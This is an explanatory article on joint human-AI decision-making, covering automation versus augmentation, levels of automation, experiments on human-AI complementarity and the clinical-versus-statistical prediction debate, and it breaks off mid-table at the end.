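# Joint decisions by humans and AI: assistance, automation and whether the combination works

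## Joint decisions, and the difference between assisting and replacing

A joint decision is one whose outcome depends on both a person's judgement and the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For example, a radiologist may read a breast scan alongside a program's estimate of the chance of cancer, a loan officer may consider an application alongside a credit score, and a judge deciding on bail may see an estimate of the risk that the defendant will not return for trial. Usually the AI advises and the person decides, though there are other ways to divide the work. Engineers, psychologists, computer scientists, management scholars and lawyers have studied whether the person and the AI together decide better than either would alone and, where they do not, whether there is still a good reason to keep the person involved.

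Much of the discussion uses the terms automation and augmentation. *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) describes automation as machines taking over a human task, and augmentation as people working closely with machines to perform one. In decisions, automation means that the AI decides in place of a person, and augmentation means that it assists a person who still decides. The distinction is useful but less robust than one might expect, and the explanation starts with what a decision contains beyond a prediction.

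### From a prediction to a decision

Most of the AI systems in question produce predictions. A program that reads breast scans might estimate that a woman has a 3% chance of cancer. Whether to call her back for further tests depends on the threshold for acting, and setting that threshold requires a judgement of how bad it would be to miss a cancer and how bad it would be to call back a healthy woman.

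Let p be the chance of cancer, B the benefit of recalling a woman who has it, and C the harm of recalling a woman who does not (worry, perhaps a biopsy). Recall is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (B + C). Suppose one screening programme values catching a cancer at 49 times the harm of a needless recall. Its threshold is 1/50, or 2%, so it recalls the woman whose scan gave a 3% chance of cancer. A programme that puts the ratio at 19 has a threshold of 5% and does not recall her, although both programmes have read the same prediction correctly.

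When the radiologist and the program disagree, they may disagree about the scan or only about the threshold, and the case record often will not show which. A program that displays the word "recall" instead of a percentage also applies a threshold that someone at the developer or the hospital chose. Final authority, meaning the power to settle the decision when the person and the AI disagree, is therefore only part of the power in the process, because a radiologist can have it and still be working largely with someone else's values.

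### Who does what

In the most common arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. A radiologist, for example, sees the scan and the program's estimate, in either order, and then makes the diagnosis. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, and more than 95% of the systems in them worked this way. Most of what researchers know about joint decisions therefore concerns AI advice.

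Approval and veto put the AI's answer first. The program drafts the decision and the radiologist signs it or stops it. A great deal then turns on what happens if she does nothing. If no letter goes out until she signs, she is a human in the loop, someone who must act or approve before a decision takes effect. If the letters go out by themselves while she watches a list and can pull one back, she is a human on the loop. Both phrases are common in the debate over autonomous weapons, where a human out of the loop has no part in the action at all. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a human in the loop when people help to build a model, for example by labelling its data, which is a different subject.)

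Under deferral, the AI decides some cases and passes the others to a person. For example, the program might clear every scan where it estimates the chance of cancer at below one in a thousand, and send the rest to the radiologist. No person reviews the cleared scans, so the clinic uses automation for some women and augmentation for others. The results depend on how the rule sorts the scans, and designing such rules is a separate research problem.

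A clinic can also divide the work within a single case. The program outlines and measures every suspicious spot, and the radiologist, who has the earlier scans and the patient's history, works out what the spots mean. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that many experiments would have gone better if the AI had done only the parts it was clearly better at. But only three of the experiments they collected divided the sub-tasks in advance. Their average result was favourable but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

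Finally, a formula can combine the two judgments. The radiologist and the program each estimate the chance of cancer without seeing the other's estimate, and the formula takes a weighted average. If she puts the chance at 1% and the program puts it at 5%, equal weights give 3%. That is above the 2% threshold, so the woman is recalled, although the radiologist alone would not have recalled her. Blattberg and Hoch described the equal-weights version in the subtitle of a 1990 article on managerial intuition, "50% model + 50% manager". Final authority lies with whoever chose the weights and the threshold, and nobody has it over an individual case.

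### Where the ideas came from

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is much older than present-day AI. In 1951 a group of ten American psychologists under Paul Fitts wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) for the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the future US air-traffic system. The report described four possible roles for the human operator. The operator could have no role, with control fully automatic; monitor an automatic system and take over in emergencies; perform certain critical functions in a semi-automatic system; or stay in primary control, with the help of better displays and computers.

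Engineers remember the report for its eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, now usually called the Fitts list. The group judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. It judged machines superior in speed, force, routine repetition, short-term storage, deduction, calculation and doing many things at once. The group qualified the comparison because nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. That caution was justified, since perceiving patterns and generalising from examples, both listed as human strengths, are now the core of machine learning.

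Fitts and his colleagues also held that people make poor monitors in certain kinds of task, because they become bored and inattentive during long periods of inactivity. Someone who must take over in an emergency needs to have been following the traffic before it began. The group concluded that machines should generally monitor people, although the usual idea was that people should monitor machines. Morris Viteles, the psychologist who chaired the sponsoring committee, warned in the report's foreword that readers might dispute this conclusion, and added that research could settle it.

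In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. Computers would do the "routinizable work" that prepares the way for a decision. Licklider had kept a rough log of his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He contrasted symbiosis with systems in which machines had already replaced people, and the remaining staff were there "more to help than to be helped", doing the work that engineers had failed to automate. He did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He was willing to concede that machines would outdo the human brain in the distant future, and thought the productive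 period before then might last 10, 15 or even 500 years.

The programme of augmentation comes from Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), his October 1962 report for the US Air Force's research office, deals with human capability in general, including decision-making. A later version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defines the aim as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and derive solutions. It counts both faster and better comprehension as gains.

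### Degrees of automation

Fitts's group had sketched four roles. By the late 1970s engineers wanted a finer scale, and *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) supplied one with ten levels. The report dealt with teleoperators, vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance, but the scale has since spread to almost every field that uses computers. Later writers usually give the levels as follows.

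| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
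| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

At levels 2 to 4, the system gives advice. At level 5 it acts only if the person approves, and this is the last level at which she is in the loop. At level 6 she is on the loop, meaning that the system acts unless she vetoes the decision in time. From level 7 up, she learns of a decision only after it has taken effect, if at all, so she can at best undo it.

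The weakness of a single scale is that most systems do several things and do not automate them equally. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In the screening clinic, the scanner may capture the image almost by itself and the program may do most of the analysis, while the radiologist decides whether to recall the patient and the booking system sends the letter unaided. Breast screening therefore has a separate level of automation for each function. The same paper also cautions that automation alters the work left to people as well as taking some of it over, and that operators may have extra work to do in coordinating with the machine. A radiologist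 working with a program, for example, has the new task of judging the program.

### Where assisting turns into replacing

Replacing and assisting are hard to tell apart partly because a program can replace a person at one task while assisting that person in the wider job. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's standard for designers, defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a person formerly carried out. By that definition, a program that measures the density of breast tissue has automated a task. The radiologist who used to estimate the density by eye still reads the scan, now with a better measurement, so the program has also augmented her job.

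Formal authority can also obscure who is making the decisions. Suppose the radiologist has the last word on every scan but follows the program's recommendation every time for a year. This is formally augmentation, but the program in effect makes the decisions, and the hospital would have recalled the same women without her. Still, a lack of overrides (decisions that depart from the AI's recommendation) doesn't prove that she has stopped judging, because she may have read each scan carefully and reached the same answer. Licklider anticipated that an analyst would have trouble separating the contributions of a person and a computer if both found relevant precedents and the computer then suggested the course that the person's intuition already favoured. An experimenter can separate them by changing or withholding the advice on some scans and seeing whether the radiologist's decisions change.

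Raisch and Krakowski argue that an organisation must choose between automating a task and augmenting it at any one moment, but that over a longer period each tends to lead to the other. In both of their main examples, experts helped develop an AI system that then did one of their tasks without them. Experienced personnel managers at the bank JP Morgan Chase spent a year working with a system to find what predicted a candidate's later performance and to remove biased predictors. The bank automated the assessment of candidates once the model seemed robust. At the fragrance company Symrise, master perfumers worked for two years with a system trained on 1.7 million fragrances, confirming or rejecting the links it proposed between ingredients and groups of customers. The company then automated the generation of new formulas.

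Automating idea generation at Symrise changed the steps before and after it. Perfumers now enter the customer's wishes and constraints before the system searches, then choose one of its formulas and refine it with the system, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. Their work as a whole therefore involves more interaction with AI than before. An automated task can also return to people. If banks come to need recruits with data-science skills, which rarely appear in the records of past employees, the hiring model will become less accurate, and people will have to return to the task and rework it.

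That last step is a forecast, since the bank had not taken it, and two firms can illustrate the argument but cannot show how common the pattern is. Raisch and Krakowski also expected the mixture of automated and augmented tasks to persist partly because a machine could do only the one task it was trained for, which is no longer true of general-purpose AI models. Their argument about responsibility does not depend on the state of the technology. They hold that only people can take responsibility for an outcome, and that people can do so only if they keep some involvement in the task and some control over it.

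### Two standards of success

Whether a joint decision "works" depends on the comparison. The lower standard is that the pair performs better than the person alone. The higher standard, complementarity, is that the pair performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the first "human augmentation" and the second "human-AI synergy". The first term is a little unfortunate, since "augmentation" in the rest of the literature refers to an arrangement, whether or not it helps.

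A set of experiments illustrates the difference. People saw an item and an AI's prediction about it, and in some conditions a description of how accurate the AI was on items of that type. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same across tasks. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 69%. A developer could truthfully advertise the 14-point gain over people alone, but the combination was 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. In another task, classifying images of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. The combination beat the better of the two by 9 points, which is complementarity.

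The pair did worse than the AI on the hotel reviews and better on the birds because of when people followed the AI's advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. When there are only two possible answers, genuine or fake, every mistake by the pair is one or the other. In 100 reviews, the AI makes 27 mistakes and the pair makes 31, so people must have rejected correct advice four more times than they caught the AI's mistakes. The averages don't show how often they did either, because different combinations give the same 69% accuracy. People could have caught none of the AI's mistakes, over-relying 27 times and under-relying 4 times. They could also have caught 10, over-relying 17 times and under-relying 14 times, which would mean they often overrode the AI and were usually wrong when they did. On the birds, the pair beat the AI by 17 images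 in every 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes.

People can over-rely or under-rely on a system without being careless. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has good reason to follow a system that is right 73% of the time. If they always followed it, they would over-rely on it in the 27% of cases where it is wrong, but they would still be right more often than the pair in the experiment. Eliminating over-reliance is therefore a poor goal if it increases under-reliance by more.

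Which standard to apply depends on which alternatives are available. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a gain over the person alone can be the right thing to measure. Where an institution could use the AI by itself, it needs to know whether there is complementarity, meaning that the combination does better than either the person or the AI alone. On average, the combinations in the experiments they reviewed outperformed the person alone but not the better of the two working alone. Licklider and Engelbart both compared the partnership with an unaided person, because in 1960 a machine could seldom do the job alone. Either standard also depends on how performance is measured. Simple accuracy treats a missed cancer and a needless recall as equal mistakes, which hardly any screening programme would accept.

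Opinion divides roughly four ways on whether to keep a person in the process. Some researchers and designers think that a person and an AI, properly combined, decide better than either alone. Others would let the better predictor decide by itself, because they think a weaker judge who can override it will mostly add mistakes. Many lawyers and philosophers argue that a person must make certain decisions about people, however accurate the machine is. Critics of human oversight argue that a reviewer often changes little, and that having one falsely reassures everyone else that somebody is in control.

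## The view that people and AI decide better together

People and AI systems tend to make mistakes on different cases. If a radiologist misses some cancers and a program misses others, someone who always knew which of them to believe would miss fewer than either. Even a radiologist who is no better than the program can help if she is right on some of the scans it gets wrong and has some way of recognising those scans. Supporters of joint decisions conclude that a person could improve on even a very good AI, as long as it still makes mistakes.

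Supporters of this view accept that a combination should do better than either the person or the AI alone. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that without such complementarity, "one could simply rely on humans alone or on AI alone". Supporters also accept that combinations often miss this standard, as they did on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. They argue that the result depends on the person, the AI and how the two work together. This could become an excuse, since someone can always blame a failure on poor design. The view is not much use unless its supporters can predict which combinations will succeed.

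### Different information and different abilities

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why people and AI might decide better together. First, they may have different information. A radiologist can talk to the patient and read records that the program doesn't have, while a driver-assistance system has laser measurements of the road that the driver can't see. Second, they may differ in what they can do with the same information. People can learn a task from a few tries and draw on a general understanding of the world, whereas a model needs a lot of data but can detect very small variations in it.

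They also propose a way to measure how much of the possible gain a pair achieves. Suppose an AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong, a person gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5 of the same cases. The AI is the more accurate of the two, so the most the pair could gain is to correct its 13 mistakes. The person already has the right answer to 8 of these, and the pair only has to choose it. The other 5 require an answer that neither had at the start. For example, a radiologist might suspect a malignant tumour where the program reports no tumour, then correctly decide it is benign after studying the region the program marked. If the pair ends with 9 mistakes, it has made 4 of the 13 possible corrections, or 31%.

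Their first experiment tested the effect of giving people information that the AI lacked. People recruited online estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI based its estimates on the street, the city, the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw these data, and 48 of the 101 in the final analysis also saw a photograph of each house. Participants made their own estimate, saw the AI's estimate and then adjusted it as they thought best. The average price in the data set was about $703,000, and the average errors were as follows.

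| | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with the AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Without the photograph, the pair's error was slightly lower than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the photograph, the pair's error was significantly lower than the AI's, by about $15,000, or 9%. People who were much worse than the AI on their own could therefore improve on it once they had something to add. Where their own first estimate was better than the AI's, they achieved only 45% of the available improvement, which reduced the average error by about $27,900 per house. They also made other estimates worse than the AI's, which increased the average error by about $12,800.

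The researchers created this advantage by withholding the photograph from the AI, and a developer could remove it by using a model that reads images. The result applies best where people have information that is hard to put into a computer. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports another house-price experiment, which used two AIs of similar accuracy. People improved more with the AI that supplied more complementary information, but the experiment compared them with their own first guesses, not with the AI.

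In the second experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, the person and the AI had the same information but different abilities. Participants sorted 15 distorted photographs into categories such as dog, car or airplane, first alone and then with an AI's answer. One group saw answers from an ordinary image classifier, and the other saw answers from a classifier that the researchers had trained partly on people's answers so that it would do well on images people find hard. Each classifier was wrong on 4 of the 15 images, and participants alone were wrong on about 4.5. After seeing the AI's answers, participants made an average of 3.7 mistakes with the ordinary classifier and 2.2 with the specially trained one.

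The gap arose because participants shared fewer mistakes with the specially trained classifier than with the ordinary one. On average, they had the right answer to only about one of the ordinary classifier's four mistakes, but to 3.7 of the specially trained classifier's four. They corrected about 3.3 of those, and added roughly 1.5 mistakes on images that the classifier had got right. On the whole, people kept using the classifier's good answers even though it failed on pictures they found easy.

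The special training made the classifier less accurate overall. It was wrong on 34% of all the test images, compared with 27% for the ordinary classifier. The researchers chose 15 images on which the two were equally accurate. This isolates the effect of making different mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a human-AI pair would benefit from giving up 7 points of accuracy to get that difference.

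### Combining two kinds of confidence

Hemmer and colleagues took their photographs from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), in which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used a statistical model, rather than a person, to combine human and AI answers. In that study, 145 people made nearly 29,000 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same pictures, but the people never saw the networks' answers.

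The two kinds of confidence are hard to compare because a network gives a probability for every category, while a person gives one category and a confidence rating. The statistical model assumes that both have a hidden score for each category, which tends to be higher for the correct one. A person's answer and rating are noisy measurements of their scores. Using pictures with known answers, the researchers estimated how informative each kind of confidence was and how strongly the person's scores correlated with the network's. For a new picture, the model infers the most probable category from the person's answer and rating and the network's probabilities.

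A person who is less accurate than the network overall can still improve the joint decision, because their answer prevails only when their record at that level of confidence is strong enough. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a picture shows either a car or a boat, which are equally common. The network gives "car" a 60% chance, or odds of 3 to 2. A person answers "boat" with high confidence, and such answers have been right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two judgements are independent, the odds multiply to 8 to 3 in favour of "boat", or about 73%. If the person had been unsure, with a record of only 55% at that confidence, "car" would have stayed ahead.

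Independence matters because two judges who share their mistakes add little to each other. Steyvers and colleagues put the correlation between a person's hidden scores and a network's at about 0.4. Between two people it was about 0.7, and between two networks it was 0.65 to 0.75. Their mathematics shows how much this is worth. Let h and m be how clearly the person and the machine separate the right category from the wrong ones (the gap between their average scores, divided by the spread), and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the spreads are equal, the pair's separation D is given by

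D² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²).

Pairing a machine with m = 1 and a person with h = 0.8 gives D = 1.09 when their correlation is 0.4. Pairing the same machine with a second, equally good machine gives D = 1.08 when their correlation is 0.7. The weaker person improves the result slightly more than the second machine does because the person's correlation with the first machine is lower.

Asking people how sure they are is an easy way to make the combination more accurate. On the most distorted pictures, a combination that used only the chosen categories was right 63.6% of the time. Adding people's confidence ratings raised this to 68.6%, and adding the networks' probabilities as well raised it to 72.2%.

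Steyvers and colleagues used "complementarity" in an unusual sense, to mean that a person and a network together beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. In one way this is harder than the usual test, since two networks, properly combined, should do at least as well as one. Mixed pairs passed only when the person and the network were fairly similar in accuracy. AlexNet, an old and weak network, did not always add as much as a second person. Similarly, as AI improves, a person may add less than a second network would, and all five networks in the study are now old. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, on real forecasting tasks, current models do not naturally have the pattern of errors formally required for a gain.

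A formula that combines a person's judgment with an AI's can also get more information from the two than a person with final authority will. The formula has a record of how often each level of confidence was right, while a radiologist who disagrees with a program has to judge that herself, usually without such a record.

### Dividing the work of a team

Many decisions require someone to work out what the goal is, find the relevant facts and notice when the situation has changed, as well as choose between answers. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore borrow from research on collective intelligence, which studies how groups perform well together. They divide a team's thinking into reasoning, memory and attention, and describe what people and AI could each contribute.

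In reasoning, the AI keeps track of stated goals, checks for inconsistencies and can play devil's advocate, while people weigh the competing values and answer for the decision. In memory, the AI stores past decisions and records who has which expertise. Human teams often fail to use knowledge they already have because they don't know which member has it. But a language model's output can sound confident when it is false or outdated, so people have to check it. They also contribute practical know-how that nobody has written down. In attention, the AI monitors large streams of information without tiring, looking for routine signals that people miss, and people handle unusual cases. In coordination, people decide who has which powers and when a case should go to someone more senior, and the AI runs the procedure and logs what happened.

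In a screening clinic, the program could check every scan for suspicious spots and retrieve similar past cases. The radiologist would concentrate on scans that look odd and challenge the program's reading before accepting it.

The framework leads to five design principles:

- The team should state its goals and limits at the start, including which actions need human review.
- It should keep shared records that show where information came from and how the team reached a decision.
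- It should settle in advance which alerts reach people, when people should question the AI and what happens if they disagree.
- It should give each member a defined role. In lending, for example, the AI could score the applications while loan officers decide borderline cases and explain the outcome to applicants.
- It should practise together, and evaluate how it works as well as how often it is right.

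The advice is sensible, but the paper is conceptual and has no data of its own. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. The framework shows where a team might gain, but not how much or whether the gain would outweigh the effort of coordination. Like the Fitts list, it could also become outdated quickly as machines improve.

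### An optimisation method, a language model and a person

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests this view more directly by studying a seller who must keep reordering a product without knowing future demand. Ordering too little loses sales, and ordering too much means paying to hold the stock. A standard optimisation method calculates a target stock level from past demand and the expected delivery time. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, receives this recommendation along with the product description, the date and the sales history. It then makes its own recommendation, which can differ from the first, and gives its reasons. A person sees both recommendations and the reasons, then places the order.

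Across 1,320 test problems with no people involved, the optimisation method scored 0.445, the language model 0.494 and the two in sequence 0.538. The score is profit as a share of what the seller would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over. The optimisation method did well when demand was stable but badly when orders sometimes vanished in transit, because it kept counting them as on their way. The language model could often detect that an order was lost.

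In the human part of the experiment, 69 classroom volunteers played games based on real clothing sales. The full sequence of optimisation method, language model and person scored 0.534, about 10% more than the better baseline's 0.484. The score was only 0.464 when the language model placed the orders and the person could only write guidance every four periods, so people added more when they had final authority over each order.

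Participants in the "human alone" baseline, which scored 0.466, already had the optimisation method's advice. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because it resembles current business practice, and the experiment shows that a language model improved on that practice and that a person improved on the automated methods. But nobody played without advice, so the experiment doesn't compare the team with an unaided person. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points to a more general difficulty, since many real settings have more than two contributors and the structure of the workflow can affect the result. With three contributors, it is less obvious what "the person alone" and "the AI alone" should mean.

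An average gain can also arise when weak players copy the AI and strong players ignore it. The group's average then beats both the AI's score and the group's unassisted average, although no player beats both the AI's score and their own unassisted score. Baek and colleagues checked for this in each of the three games. The average individual gain was clearly positive in one game and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the other two.

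They also estimated the minimum share of players who gained from the language model by comparing the distributions of scores with and without it. The estimates were 60%, 30% and 36%. Each comes from the largest gap between the two distributions, which tends to be above zero by chance when each group has only about 20 players. The 60% is therefore much better evidence than the other two.

The players seem to have helped by changing the language model's recommended orders at particular times. In a game with lost deliveries, they ordered more than it recommended in the later periods, when it had failed to detect some of the losses. In a game about blazers, they ordered less in summer and more towards autumn. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the language model contribute the same kind of reasoning but make somewhat different mistakes. If so, people could contribute less as AI improves,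 since they would have less to correct if a model reliably detected lost deliveries.

### What a complementarity score is evidence of

Even a clear gain over both baselines may be less informative than it seems. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, set out a philosophical objection to the measure before defending a role for it. Researchers can calculate the score only once they have the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to follow the AI on the patient in front of her. The score is also relative, so a pair that is right 60% of the time achieves complementarity if its members alone manage 50% and 55%, even though it is wrong in two cases in five. An overall gain can also hide worse results for a particular group of patients.

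Their reply draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. They treat the person, the AI and their working procedure as a single process of this kind. A patient who can't check a diagnosis may still have good reason to accept it if the process behind it is reliable. A history of complementarity is one piece of evidence of reliability, because it indicates that the person and the AI were more reliable together than either would have been alone. Other evidence includes tests on similar cases, staff training, monitoring, and checks after the AI has changed.

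On this account, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. No pair can beat a perfect AI, but a person who always deferred to one would still be part of a reliable process. This reply seems right as far as it goes, though it gives complementarity only a limited role. For the patient, the pair's own error rate is more direct evidence of reliability than its margin over the person or the AI alone. That margin matters more to the hospital, which has to decide whether to keep paying for both.

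Ferrario and colleagues propose that institutions should weigh the gain from people and AI deciding together against the time, money and effort it takes, and set a minimum improvement per unit of resources used. They imagine a forensic examiner who uses software to compare voice recordings. The examiner and the software usually agree. Further checking improves accuracy only slightly, but each extra round takes scarce expert time and can delay a court hearing.

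## The view that the better predictor should decide alone

The forensic examiner's extra checks take time but improve accuracy. If she were usually wrong when she disagreed with the software, they would make the answers worse. Some researchers think this is the normal situation. They argue that when one party predicts clearly better than the other, it should decide alone. In principle that could be the person, but these researchers have nearly always argued for the formula, and most of their evidence long predates present-day AI.

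### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the question in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Test scores, life history, interview ratings and other facts about someone can be used to predict, for example, whether that person will break parole. A clinician weighs the facts informally, while a formula combines the same facts by a fixed rule. Meehl was comparing ways of combining facts, not kinds of facts. An interviewer's impression that a patient is withdrawn can go into a formula just as a test score can.

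The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each, such as age, type of crime and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists did about as well as this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted students' first-year grades from an aptitude test and their high-school record. The counsellors had the same information, plus further tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

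Meehl found about 20 such studies. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, once a statistical error in one was corrected. The paper also summarises a much larger review, which William Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000, of 136 studies of human behaviour and health, from medical diagnosis to parole and business failure. A study counted for one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that test, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. The version published in 2000 has almost the same split. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a separate 2006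 review of 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured the formula, 38% were level and 10% favoured the clinician.

In most of Grove's studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and they never had less. Their training and experience made little difference. The eight studies in which they predicted better had no obvious feature in common, so the review found no type of prediction in which clinicians could specialise. Ties also slightly favour the formula, because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision.

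All this shows that a formula usually predicts at least as well as a person alone. It doesn't show that a formula does better than a person who has seen its answer, which is the comparison that matters for most joint decisions today. Some recent medical trials have made that comparison, and AI alone did better. Grove and Meehl dismissed the suggestion that clinicians could simply use both methods. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant. That is a good argument for giving one method the final say, but the committee's opinion could still be one of the equation's inputs, much as Steyvers and colleagues fed people's answers into a statistical model. Someone who thinks the better predictor should decide alone can still want human judgement as evidence, while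 rejecting a human veto on each case.

### Why a simple formula can beat an expert

A statistician normally chooses the weights in a formula, such as how much test scores count compared with grades, to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. Dawes (1979) studied formulas with cruder weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. For one kind, called a model of the judge, a researcher finds the weights that best reproduce an expert's judgements, then uses the formula in place of the expert. Another kind puts all the facts on a common scale and counts them equally. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

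| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (clinical psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| First-year graduate grades (Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| First-year graduate grades (Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

A formula that imitates an expert can predict better than the expert, even though all its weights come from the expert's own judgements. The usual explanation is that people weigh the same evidence differently from day to day, perhaps because of the case they saw just before, whereas a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. If a fifth of the variation in a psychologist's ratings is random, removing it multiplies the correlation with the outcome by 1/√0.8, or about 1.12. That would raise the correlation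 from 0.28 to 0.31, which is the difference in the first row.

Consistency can't explain why equal weights did better still. Dawes also tried random weights, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against, and these did about as well as the models of the judges. The experts' contribution was therefore to know which facts mattered and in which direction, and their weights added little. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, for example, doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the recorded features did predict survival.

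None of the correlations for predicting students' later ratings is high. A dean dismissed a similar result, a correlation of 0.4 for the formula against 0.2 for the committee, by saying "Twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that nobody had shown that any method could predict the remaining variation.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein built their book *Noise* (2021) around unwanted variation in judgements that ought to agree. Executives at an insurance company expected two of their underwriters to differ by around 10% when pricing the same risk. The typical difference was 55%. Such errors don't cancel out, since the firm loses customers when it charges too much and money when it charges too little. For repeated judgements of a single case, the relationship is

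average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the spread of the judgements around their average. If underwriters quote $300 too much on average, with a spread of $400, the typical error is √(300² + 400²), or $500. A formula that always quotes $300 too much has an error of only $300, although it is just as biased. Kahneman and his co-authors don't conclude that formulas should take over everywhere, because averaging several independent judgements also reduces noise.

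Recht gives a more general reason why formulas predict better than people. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 70 of them will complete parole successfully. Predicting success for all of them gives 70 correct answers. A parole officer who sees only the same records, and predicts success for 70 prisoners picked at random, can expect to be right about 58 times (49 successes and 9 failures). Whatever the scoring rule, the best prediction for people with the same data depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them, which is a statistical question. Recht calls the contest "a rigged game" because agreeing to score predictions by their average success already settles which kind of method will win. But the argument assumes a short list of possible outcomes, data that a computer can read, a future that resembles the past, and an officer who knows nothing about the prisoners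 that the formula lacks.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave a famous example of a person who has information that a formula leaves out. The formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would ignore the formula. Nobody thought to include this fact because it is so rare, but there may be many different rare facts that together affect a fair number of cases.

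Meehl accepted all this, but expected people to see exceptions like the broken leg where there were none. Grove and Meehl explain that the cast is unusual because anyone can check for it and everyone knows that it keeps people at home. When a parole board makes an exception because a prisoner seems to have changed, it can't be sure that the change is real or that it will affect reoffending. People also tend to remember the exceptions that turned out well. Dawes adds that an exception can be unfair to someone else. If a university makes an exception for a low-scoring applicant with a special talent, it rejects a higher-scoring applicant whose talents nobody looked into.

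The studies give some support to this expectation. Where the clinician and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases on which they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and they seldom do. But many disagreements may have nothing to do with special facts. Suppose a clinician disagrees with a formula about 100 patients, with two possible outcomes for each. In 10 cases she has noticed a real broken leg, and she is right about 9 of them. In the other 90 she has only weighed the ordinary facts differently, and she is right about 36. The results depend on which of her disagreements the hospital accepts:

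| Policy | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
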